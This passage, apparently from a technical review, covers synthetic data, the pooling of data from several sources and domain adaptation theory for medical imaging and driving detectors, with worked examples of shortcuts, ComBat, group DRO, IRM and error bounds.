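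The first task was to recognise breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, in tissue images from five hospitals that stain their samples differently. On a hospital left out of training, generated images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy by 48.5% relative to a model with no augmentation, but by only 3.2% relative to a model trained with the colour changes alone. The colour changes alone therefore gave most of the benefit for the new hospital. The full method did more to even out results among the training hospitals, cutting the gap between the best and the worst by 20 percentage points.

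For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on images from Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested on the NIH collection, which neither the generator nor the classifier had used. The average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%. All versions had the same number of training steps, which avoids the unequal comparison that Zeng and colleagues found in driving.

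The largest gains were in dermatology, when the training set included at most 100 images from the less common sex. The model's sensitivity to three high-risk skin conditions (the share of cases it caught) rose by 27.3% on patients similar to those in the training set and by 63.5% on Australian patients. The experiment favoured the method because the generator had trained on unlabelled Australian images and the sex that was scarce in training was more common in the Australian test. Fixing the imbalance therefore had an unusually large effect on the average.

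Moroianu and colleagues extended the X-ray work to five collections and compared four ways of using generated images. They trained on up to 66,000 real images from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection, and 565,000 generated ones. The table gives the average AUC.

| Test collection | Real only | Generated only | Mixed together | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
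| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing generated and real images helped on three of the four outside collections but not at the home hospital. Training on generated images first and then fine-tuning on real ones did at least as well everywhere. This way, fewer than 10,000 real images were enough to match a model trained on all 66,000. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on real images corrects errors the network learned from the generated ones. The gap in missed diagnoses between the best-served and worst-served groups also fell by 19.3% on average, but on PadChest the gap in AUC between groups of different age and sex grew by 6.8%.

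Rehman and colleagues also report better accuracy and smaller gaps between groups with their generated X-rays. None of the three teams measured whether patients fared better. Some labels of real images are also doubtful, since Moroianu and colleagues used disease labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports.

### How much synthetic data to add

The studies support very different ratios.

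| Study | Task | Amount of synthetic data and result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Detecting objects in driving scenes | 420 samples, or 1.5% of the real total, helped. Using five times as many scenes lowered mAP from 40.7 to 39.7 |
| *SynthDrive* | Detecting objects in driving scenes | Adding 20% raised mAP by 2.1% |
| Ktena and colleagues | Tissue images | Half synthetic |
| Ktena and colleagues | Skin images | 75% synthetic worked best |
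| Ktena and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 100% synthetic worked best |
| Moroianu and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Gains from mixing levelled off at about five synthetic images per real one |

Part of the difference may be that chest X-rays have much the same layout, while a street scene contains many objects at different distances, which leaves more room for error in generated images. Variety also matters more than volume. When Zeng and colleagues doubled their 420 samples by restyling them as rain or night, mAP rose from 40.7 to 41.2, although adding more scenes had lowered it.

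A team with plenty of real driving data should start with a few percent of synthetic examples, try several larger amounts, and choose the one that works best on real validation images. If it has a very large synthetic set, it should also try training on that first and finishing with real data. No study here supports dropping real images when they are available, and Ktena and colleagues warn against it even though their X-ray classifier performed best without real images.

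The overall share of synthetic data can mislead when the gap being filled is narrow. If the detector's team adds 1,480 synthetic pedestrians on foggy nights to its 100,000 real ones, only 1.5% of the training set is synthetic, but 98.7% of the foggy-night examples are. The detector would then learn about foggy nights almost entirely from the generator's output.

### How synthetic data fail

A network can learn to recognise the generator's artefacts instead of the hazard. Rendered people may have unusually sharp edges, and a diffusion model may leave a faint texture around whatever it inserts. If every synthetic image contains a pedestrian, that texture perfectly predicts "person" in training, but real streets don't have it. Adding synthetic images of empty roads and clear days to the training set weakens the connection, but it doesn't help if the artefact appears only around what the model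 inserts. In that case, the team can use the same tool to insert harmless objects such as bins.

Even good generators produce images that differ measurably from real ones. Zeng and colleagues regenerated the whole nuScenes validation set with Dream4Drive, and a detector trained on real images scored 24.4 mAP on the regenerated set, against 36.1 on the original. Misplaced objects and an unfamiliar look could both contribute to the drop, and the score doesn't separate their effects.

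Some scenes are implausible in ways that a single frame doesn't reveal. Zeng and Dong describe world models in which objects vanish, camera views contradict each other or cars move impossibly, with errors building up as the video gets longer. If, hypothetically, each second had a 1% chance of a serious error, a one-minute video would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one. Developers steer some generators towards danger by having them maximise a formula for it, such as one that rewards a short time to collision. These generators may score well by making a driver behave as no real driver would. They may also keep returning to a few kinds of crash, so that 10,000 generated hazards cover a narrower range than 100 real ones.

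Generators have the most difficulty with conditions missing from their own training data. RoentGen-v2 had only 2,452 real images of Asian patients to learn from. Moroianu and colleagues wrote equal numbers of prompts for four racial and ethnic groups, and by their counts about 37% of the prompts for Asian patients failed the filter, compared with less than 0.2% for each other group. They attribute this to the small sample, though the network that classified race may have contributed. The filter caught these failures, but it might not catch others. A generator asked for a foggy night might return a convincing but inaccurate picture of a dark street with a grey haze over it, and a filter trained on similar data would accept it.

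To generate events its cars have never met, Waymo starts from a model trained on a vast range of videos. This is reasonable for the appearance of a tornado or a flood, but less convincing for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no laser measurements and Waymo has to transfer the knowledge through further training on data from its own sensors. If its cars have never scanned a tornado, it has no real scan to compare with the generated one.

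### Do generated hazards make real roads safer?

Supporters of synthetic data argue that some real data is impractical to collect. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) point out in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* that developers can't expect to find a real dataset in which the recording car is about to hit someone, and they can't ethically create one. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and the company still considers some events almost impossible to record at scale. Simulation lets it prepare for these events before its cars encounter them.

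Zeng and Dong make the critics' case that better results on generated hazards may not reduce risk on real roads. If the generated hazards represent 20% of the real risk and training on them halves that part, a test on similar generated hazards shows a 50% improvement, but the total risk falls by only 10%. If the same training also raises the risk from everything else by 15%, the total rises by 2%. They say the field has no standard way to measure how many kinds of rare event a generated set covers, how plausible the events are, or how they affect safety once a model is driving. They also cite simulator tests in which driving models with similar prediction errors completed from 20% to 100% of their routes, so accurate prediction is weak evidence of safe driving.

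The ability to simulate a hazard is no evidence that a car can handle it. In February 2026 Waymo published a simulation of a flooded street, and in April one of its cars detected water on a real road and drove into it. Waymo may not have used such scenes to train the software that failed, and it has given no figures for the effect of its world model on real driving.

The critics are right about the evidence so far. Supporters have a strong case that some hazards need simulation, but that only justifies trying the method and doesn't show that it works. "No other way" is also too strong for many hazards, because developers can pull a dummy across a closed road in artificial fog or reconstruct near misses from dashcam footage. Waymo considers reconstruction from dashcam footage the most realistic use of its model.

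A fair trial would train two versions of the same model for the same time, one with the generated hazards and one without, and test both on real recordings of rare events that neither the model nor the generator had used. Results should be reported separately for ordinary driving and for each kind of hazard, including kinds that nobody generated. If the added data cut the miss rate from 20% to 10%, about 200 independent real events for each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Few companies have that many recordings of one rare hazard, but several companies together might. A lower miss rate would not show whether the car brakes in time, so the final evidence would have to come from crashes and near misses per encounter with the hazard, before and after the change.

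## Combining data from different sources

A team that lacks real images of foggy nights can use some from another company. These images avoid the artefacts of a simulator, but they come from a different camera and follow different labelling rules. Hospitals that pool X-rays of a rare disease have the same problem. A model trained on pooled data can do better at every hospital than one trained at a single hospital, but it can also do worse.

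### How sources differ

Two collections of the same kind of image can come from very different populations. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared four public collections of chest X-rays. Edema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26% of the images in Stanford's CheXpert and in 1.2% of those in PadChest, a Spanish collection.

Labelling rules differ too. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which a program extracted labels for the 142,928 training images from radiologists' reports, while radiologists labelled the test images themselves. A radiologist writing a report may leave out an old, harmless finding that a person labelling the image would mark.

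Sensor position can make datasets differ more than people, devices and procedures do together. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, studied models that use a phone's motion sensors to recognise walking, running or climbing stairs. They measured how easily a simple classifier could tell two datasets apart, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Datasets with different people, phones and procedures but roughly the same phone position scored 0.78 on average. Datasets that differed only in where people wore the phone scored 0.91.

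Differences in format, such as units, image sizes and sampling rates, are the easiest to fix, because a program can convert them. Missing fields are harder. If the other company never recorded visibility, the detector's team has to inspect each image to find which cell of the coverage table it belongs to. Sometimes one source has only camera images and the other only lidar scans. *Heterogeneous-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Latent Space Bridging* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects such sources through unlabelled recordings from cars that carry both sensors.

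### An order of work

Developers can deal with these differences in five steps:

1. **Reconcile the labels.** Sources with different categories need a common set. For *GazeRIB* (2026), researchers merged the four categories of a COVID-19 X-ray collection into two, pneumonia or no pneumonia, to test models from another hospital on it. Merging loses detail, but no rule can recover a distinction that one source never recorded. Omitted labels are more dangerous. If the other company left out pedestrians who were more than 70% hidden, its images teach the detector that those people are background. The team must label them or exclude those parts of the image from the loss.
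2. **Record the source of every example.** This includes the organisation, the device, the place and the date. Without it, nobody can carry out the later steps.
3. **Check whether the source predicts the label.** The team tabulates the labels by source and trains a classifier to identify the source from the input. A source becomes a shortcut when it is both recognisable and correlated with the label. Recognising it is often easy: Compton and colleagues trained a network on only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each X-ray, and it picked the right collection out of four 73% of the time.
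4. **Harmonise the measurements.** This means removing differences that come from the equipment. It follows the check on labels because a correction can remove real differences between patients when source and label are linked.
5. **Choose how much weight each source gets.** By default, each source counts in proportion to its size, so the largest one dominates.

### A shortcut created by pooling

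Suppose hospital A, a specialist centre, contributes 1,000 chest X-rays, 900 of them from sick patients. Hospital B, which screens healthy people, contributes another 1,000, 100 of them from sick patients. The hospitals use different scanners. A sign of the disease is visible in the lungs of 80% of sick patients, but something that looks like it appears in 20% of healthy ones.

A model that relies on the lungs is right 80% of the time. A model that labels every patient from A's scanner "sick" and every patient from B's "healthy" is right for 900 patients at each hospital, or 90%. Using both clues is no more accurate. At hospital A the odds of disease are 9 to 1, and the absence of the lung sign divides them by four, which still leaves odds of 9 to 4 in favour of disease. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier for the pooled data therefore uses only the scanner.

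Now suppose a third hospital, C, uses the model on 1,000 patients, 300 of them sick.

| Test patients | Model that uses the scanner | Model that uses the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| New patients from A and B, in the same proportions | 90% correct | 80% correct |
| Hospital C, if its scanner resembles A's | 30% correct, 700 false alarms | 80% correct |
| Hospital C, if its scanner resembles B's | 70% correct, all 300 sick patients missed | 80% correct |

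On a random test set from A and B, the wrong model would score higher. Splitting the same test set by hospital and diagnosis would reveal its errors, because the scanner model misclassifies every healthy patient at A and every sick patient at B.

The team could remove the correlation by keeping 100 sick and 100 healthy patients from each hospital. The scanner would no longer predict the diagnosis, and the lungs would be the best clue, but 1,600 of the 2,000 images would go unused. Alternatively, the team could keep every image and give the four groups equal total weight. Each healthy patient at A would then count nine times as much as each sick patient there, and 100 people would account for a quarter of the total weight.

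*SpurBreast* (2025) reports a similar failure with real breast scans. It selected training images so that the scanner's magnet strength correlated with the diagnosis. Networks were almost perfectly accurate in training and validation, but only about 50% accurate in testing. The pneumonia network described earlier, trained on X-rays from two institutions, was a milder case. *MIMM-X* (Fay et al., 2025) tests for shortcuts with two test sets, one without the correlation and one with it reversed. If accuracy stays the same on both, the model isn't relying on that shortcut.

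### When a second hospital lowers accuracy

Compton and colleagues measured how often pooling does harm. They trained networks on one X-ray collection, added a second, and tested both versions on patients from the two hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and recorded accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (12 ordered pairs of collections, with nine labels each), even though the larger training set included data from both test hospitals.

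In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, as it would if the network had learned the shortcut. When the researchers kept the training set the same size by replacing some of the first hospital's images with images from the second, the share of harmful additions rose from 43% to 51%. Adding a second source nearly always helped when the task was to detect an enlarged heart, which is easy to see, but often hurt when it was to detect pneumonia, which is harder to recognise.

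Part of the harm may have arisen simply because the networks classified too few patients as sick. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16%, which suggests that they classified very few patients as sick. Adding a hospital with a low rate of disease would reduce that number further, and would lower accuracy on sick patients at both hospitals even if the networks learned no shortcut. A lower threshold for diagnosis might have reduced this problem.

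The researchers then discarded healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two rates matched. This balancing improved on simple pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had been harmful, but in 14 it still did not beat training on one hospital. It also lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it removed training images.

Balancing can fail even with plenty of data, because it removes only the overall correlation between hospital and disease. Suppose a faint haze means disease at one hospital but is a scanner artefact at the other. A network can still classify hazy images more accurately by detecting which hospital they came from, so training encourages it to do so. At a third hospital, the network may misclassify images with the same haze.

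### ComBat, and how it can erase real differences

ComBat corrects measurements for differences between sites. Geneticists developed it to combine batches of laboratory samples, and brain researchers now use it to pool scans. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, which describes a project pooling brain scans to study anxiety disorder, warns that the effect of the site or scanner can be larger than that of the diagnosis.

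The method works on lists of numbers, such as the volumes of brain regions. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* gives the model for feature v of person j at site i:

yᵢⱼᵥ = αᵥ + xᵢⱼᵀβᵥ + γᵢᵥ + δᵢᵥeᵢⱼᵥ

Here αᵥ is the overall average, and xᵢⱼ holds characteristics whose effects the researchers want to keep, such as age and sex. βᵥ gives the size of those effects. The site adds γᵢᵥ to every measurement and multiplies the remaining variation, eᵢⱼᵥ, by δᵢᵥ. ComBat estimates these quantities and reverses the site's effects:

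yᵢⱼᵥ(corrected) = (yᵢⱼᵥ − αᵥ − xᵢⱼᵀβᵥ − γᵢᵥ) / δᵢᵥ + αᵥ + xᵢⱼᵀβᵥ

If the average volume is 100, and a scanner adds 6 (γ) and makes the spread 1.5 times as wide (δ), ComBat corrects a reading of 109 to (109 − 100 − 6) / 1.5 + 100 = 102. Estimates of γ and δ are unreliable for a site with few patients, so ComBat pulls them towards the values typical of that site's other features.

The correction assumes that any difference between sites that x doesn't explain comes from the site. Suppose a disease shrinks a brain region from 100 to 90, and two hospitals have identical scanners. If 90% of the patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B have the disease, the hospitals' averages are 91 and 99. If the researchers leave the disease out of x, ComBat treats the gap as a scanner effect and moves both averages to 95.

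| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients at A | 90 | 94 |
| Healthy patients at A | 100 | 104 |
| Sick patients at B | 90 | 86 |
| Healthy patients at B | 100 | 96 |
| Average gap between sick and healthy, both hospitals together | 10 | 3.6 |

Almost two thirds of the disease's effect has disappeared. Including the disease in x would prevent this, because each hospital has both sick and healthy patients to compare. If A had only sick patients and B only healthy ones, no calculation could separate the disease's effect from the scanner's. *Site effects how-to and when* warns that adding the estimated effect back can make later statistical tests overconfident. *ComBatLS* notes that ComBat methods preserve only the effects of characteristics that researchers name in advance.

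Developers of a diagnostic model can't include a new patient's diagnosis in x when they correct that patient's scan, because nobody knows it yet. They also need scans from a number of patients at a new hospital before they can estimate that hospital's γ and δ.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied ComBat to features from foundation models for tissue slides and varied how strongly the hospital was correlated with the label. With one combination of models, the correction raised a robustness score by 7.8 points on lymph-node slides but lowered it by 4.4 points on breast cancer slides. Developers therefore need to compare results with and without the correction for each task.

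### Training for the worst group, or for what stays the same

Plain training on pooled data minimises Σ (n_g/n) L_g(h), where L_g(h) is the average loss of function h in group g, and n_g of the n examples belong to that group. A team that has data from its target can instead favour sources similar to the target. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) describes this approach for sensors on bridges and buildings. The methods below need no target data.

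Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest group loss:

min over h of max over g of L_g(h)

In practice, group DRO raises the weight of whichever groups currently have the largest losses during training. Suppose one detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, and another misses 10% by day and 12% at night. If 90% of the training images are from daytime, plain training would select the first detector, which misses 7.5% on average against 10.2% for the second. Group DRO would select the second because its miss rate in its worse group is 12% rather than 30%.

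Group DRO assumes that developers have defined the groups that matter and that the target is some mixture of them. If so, the loss in the target can't exceed the largest group loss. The choice of groups can change which model group DRO selects. In the pooled-hospital example, the scanner model has a 10% error at each hospital and the lung model 20%, so group DRO would choose the scanner model if the groups were hospitals. With four groups, defined by hospital and diagnosis, the scanner model's largest error is 100%, and group DRO would choose the lung model. Group DRO can also give most of the weight to a group whose errors no training can remove, such as people completely hidden by fog, without any benefit.

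Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use features that have the same relation to the label in every source. The model consists of a part φ that extracts features and a classifier w that uses them. Training minimises the total loss Σ L_e(w∘φ) over the sources e, on the condition that no other classifier would do better with those features in any one source. The method relies on the relation between the features and the label also holding in the target.

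This assumption can fail when hospitals differ in how common the disease is. A patient with the lung sign has a 97% chance of having the disease at hospital A and a 31% chance at B. No single classifier based on the sign alone is best at both, so IRM rejects the sign. But IRM accepts the scanner, because predicting 90% for A's scanner and 10% for B's is the best use of the scanner at each hospital. Balancing the data first solves both problems in this example, because a patient with the sign then has an 80% chance of disease at either hospital and the scanner gives no information. IRM is better suited to a shortcut that varies within every source, such as a portable scanner that one hospital reserves for very sick patients and another uses for everyone.

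Neither IRM nor group DRO reliably removes shortcuts in practice. In a standard test with coloured digits, colour usually agrees with the label in training and usually disagrees with it in testing. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports about 21% accuracy on this test for plain training, IRM and group DRO, and 60% for its own method.

### Federated learning

When privacy law or company policy forbids pooling data, sites can use federated learning to train a shared model while keeping their data local. A central server sends the current model to every site, each site trains it for a while on its own data, and the sites return their updated parameters. The server averages these, usually weighting each site by its number of examples, and begins another round.

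Differences between sites can bias the averaged model. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and is trained at two hospitals of equal size. The loss at the first is θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. The loss at the second is 9(θ − 10)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 10 and rises nine times as steeply. Training on pooled data would give θ = 9. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own minimum, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5, however many rounds are run. If each hospital takes only one small step per round, the average approaches 9, but this takes many rounds of communication. Longer local training does not cause this bias when the sites' minima coincide.

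Some methods keep each site's model close to the shared one, while others let each site keep part of its model separate. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) tests the second approach on tissue images from five hospitals whose stains differ visibly in colour. All five hospitals take part in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the model would work at a new hospital. A simpler alternative is to train a separate model on each source and merge the models once at the end. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) tests this on 49 domains.

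The risks of combining sources remain in federated learning, and some become harder to find because nobody can view images from two hospitals side by side. The sites can still share counts of each label, which are enough to reveal a large difference in disease rates.

### DomainBed and WILDS

Domain generalisation methods, including IRM and group DRO, train a model on several sources to prepare it for an unseen one. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of these methods and reported that most did better than plain training. To compare them fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built the DomainBed benchmark, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used seven image collections, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and gave every method the same network and the same number of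 tuning attempts. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

Plain training on pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best of the eight specialised methods averaged 67.2%, while IRM reached 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. Plain training also beat earlier published results, which the researchers attribute to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the specialised methods may perform weakly because their added penalties raise the error on the training data.

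IRM can help, but developers may be unable to find the right settings before they have labelled examples from the place where they will use the model. On the coloured digits, IRM and plain training both averaged about 52% accuracy when the researchers chose settings using data from the training domains. When they used validation data from the test domain instead, IRM rose to 70.2% and plain training to 58.5%.

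Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that cartoons were a realistic test, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggested testing on shifts between hospitals or cities instead. WILDS, another benchmark from that period, includes such shifts, with wildlife photographs from 323 camera sites and tissue images from five hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the tissue images are still difficult for a network trained from scratch. The network's accuracy was 97% at the three training hospitals, but 79% and 67% at the other two.

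### Results with foundation models

Foundation models have changed the comparison, because fine-tuning can damage what they learned in pre-training. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) repeated the DomainBed experiment on five collections with a version of CLIP, a model pre-trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the class names. They also separated images CLIP already matched well with the right name from those it matched poorly.

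| Further training | All images | Well matched at the start | Poorly matched at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain training on pooled sources | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL, which makes features from different sources alike | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the original model | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

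Plain training made the model worse, and the most successful method preserved the original model. The researchers used recommended settings instead of tuning each method, so plain training might have done better if tuned. Plain training does well when developers leave the foundation model unchanged and train only a simple classifier on its features. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), this approach with a large CLIP model reached 98.6% accuracy on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

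That figure is weak evidence about performance in unfamiliar conditions, because CLIP's pre-training data included many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that a CLIP model trained only on natural images did much worse on drawings and paintings. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other collections. On the least familiar ones, every method that retrained the whole model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. Forcing the features to be the same across domains did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it removed useful knowledge.

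Two large comparisons from 2026 mostly support DomainBed's conclusion outside photography. Napoli and Borin ran more than 410,000 experiments on phone sensors and found that specialised training objectives rarely beat plain training consistently, while changes to the network's architecture helped more. Tuning was again a problem. Choosing among saved versions of a model using only source data captured 53% of the available improvement when the dataset changed and 26% when the phone's position changed.

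In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations such as video with sound. They call the gains from specialised methods marginal, but the gains varied by task. The best method gained one point in judging sentiment, about four to six in recognising actions in kitchen videos, and eight in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). The method that did best on two of the four kitchen comparisons came last on motors, so a team can't choose a method by its average rank. Even on motors, the best result was far below the 99.9% reached by a network trained on the target's own data.

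Medical foundation models also retain information about the source. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models for tissue slides. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital from the features of nine of them with 93% to 99% accuracy. Misclassified slides also tended to resemble slides of another class from the same hospital. A later evaluation of 20 models found that none was fully robust, even after researchers standardised the stain colours and corrected the features for differences between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the problem as unsolved, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) tries to reduce it by retraining ten models. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on such a model should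 therefore check whether the source predicts the label in its own training slides, regardless of how many hospitals contributed to the pre-training.

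## When adaptation can work: the error bounds

A team with no labelled images of foggy nights can still record hours of unlabelled video in the target city and use it to try to adapt its detector. Researchers have studied when this can succeed by proving bounds, which are limits on how large or small the error in the target domain can be.

### The bound and its three terms

The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to functions that give yes-or-no answers. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a function h in the source and target domains. Then for every h in the family that training searches,

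ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term is the source error, which developers can estimate from labelled source data.

The second term, ½ d, measures how far apart the two input distributions are. Any two functions in the family disagree on some fraction of the inputs in each domain, and ½ d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of functions. If two detectors in the family disagree on 3% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones, ½ d is at least 0.37. Differences between the domains that don't affect the output of any function in the family don't increase ½ d.

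The third term, λ, is the combined error ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) of h\*, the single function that does best on the two domains together. λ is small only if one function can do well on both.

The proof combines three inequalities. When h is wrong about a target example, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their disagreement rate in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½ d. They can disagree in the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

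### What developers can measure

Developers can estimate the distance without labels by reusing the domain classifier from the earlier test for shift. If its accuracy on equal numbers of source and target inputs is a, the estimate of ½ d is 2a − 1. The classifier that sorted 116 of 200 images correctly gives an estimate of 0.16. But fog is easy to tell from clear weather, and a classifier that is right 97% of the time gives 0.94. At that value, the bound holds even if the detector is wrong about almost every foggy image.

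Even this estimate is not safe, because a guarantee needs an upper limit on the true distance and, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a domain classifier may underestimate that distance. The full bound also includes a term for sampling error. In their experiments on product reviews, with 1,600 word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, that term is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews from each domain.

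More unlabelled data would not help estimate λ, however, because λ includes the target error of h\*. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate that error accurately would have no need to adapt a source model. Lowering the first two terms therefore does not guarantee that the adapted model will have low target error.

Most later bounds have the same gap. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, list 24 groups of results and mark 16 as containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. Zhang and Harada (2019), in *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to include the joint error in training. Without target labels, the developer has to choose an assumed value for how accurately the target's labelling rule would classify source images.

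Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that if only the distance or only λ is small, some problems defeat every method that has no target labels. This holds even under covariate shift, where the right answer for each input is the same in both domains. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, the error on such a problem is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half, however many examples the method receives.

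### Perfect alignment with every prediction wrong

Many adaptation methods convert inputs into features whose distribution is the same in both domains, then train a classifier on those features with source labels. This shrinks the first two terms of the bound. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this approach makes the third term as large as possible.

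Each input is a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 if x is above −½ and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 if x is below 1½ and 0 otherwise. A function that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, labels every input in both domains correctly, so λ = 0.

Adding 1 to source inputs and subtracting 1 from target inputs converts x to a feature z. Both domains' z values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no test on z could distinguish the domains.

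| | Input x | Feature z | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the source, the label is 1 when z is above ½, and in the target it is 1 when z is below ½. Any prediction for a given z is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates always add up to 1. A classifier with no source errors is therefore wrong about every target input. The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but the rise can't be detected from the source labels and the unlabelled target inputs.

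A different conversion, z = 2 − x for target inputs, would have worked. It also spreads the features evenly between 0 and 1, and the source classifier labels all of them correctly. Both conversions align the domains perfectly and allow zero source error, so a training objective made up of those two quantities does not favor the one that works.

### When the label proportions differ

Perfect alignment also causes errors whenever a label is more common in one domain than in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier using them must give each answer at the same rate in both. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays described earlier and about 1% of the NIH ones. A classifier that used perfectly aligned features and made no errors at Mount Sinai would therefore flag about 34% of the NIH X-rays, and at least about 33% of all NIH X-rays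 would be false alarms. For any classifier using those features, the error rates in the two domains add up to at least about 33%.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound that also covers partial alignment:

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ [D(Y_S, Y_T) − D(Z_S, Z_T)]²

D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The first D is the distance between the label proportions in the two domains, and the second is the distance between their features. The bound applies when the first is at least as large as the second. For the two hospitals with perfect alignment, the bound is about 8%, which is weaker than the direct count.

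Methods that only align features are therefore risky when the label proportions differ, and training them for longer can reduce target accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues adapted digit classifiers between collections with different label proportions, target accuracy peaked early and then declined, while source accuracy kept rising. If a team can estimate the target's proportions, it can reduce the problem by reweighting the source classes to match them. However, equal proportions don't guarantee that adaptation will work. In the interval example, half the labels are 1 in each domain, so the lower bound is zero, but the errors in the two domains still add up to 1.

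### Overlap, and what reweighting needs

Under covariate shift, there is an older method that doesn't change the features at all. It gives each source example the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

so that inputs common in the target count for more. The weighted average loss on source data then estimates the loss in the target. For the pedestrian detector, clear days fall from 95% of pedestrians in training to 60% in the city, a weight of 0.63, and darkness or fog rises from 5% to 40%, a weight of 8. Weighting the two miss rates this way gives the city's 9.2% without a single label from the city, provided the detector's miss rate within each condition stays the same.

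The method works only if the source produces every kind of input that the target does. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) calls this condition sufficient support, or overlap. It requires p_S(x) to be at least some positive number wherever p_T(x) is above zero. Foggy nights come close to violating it. Only 20 of the team's 100,000 pedestrians were seen on foggy nights, compared with 5% of those in the city, so each of the 20 gets a weight of 250, and one more miss among them raises the estimated overall miss rate by 0.25 percentage points. If the team had no foggy-night examples, the weighted average would leave those nights out, as if the detector never missed anyone in them.

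Source data can cover the target data fully even when the distance between the two distributions is large. For example, a detector trained in all weathers and then used only in fog faces a very different distribution, but its training data already cover those conditions. Aligning the features can do harm here. When Johansson and colleagues removed more and more digits from a target collection that the source fully covered, the aligned models got steadily worse.

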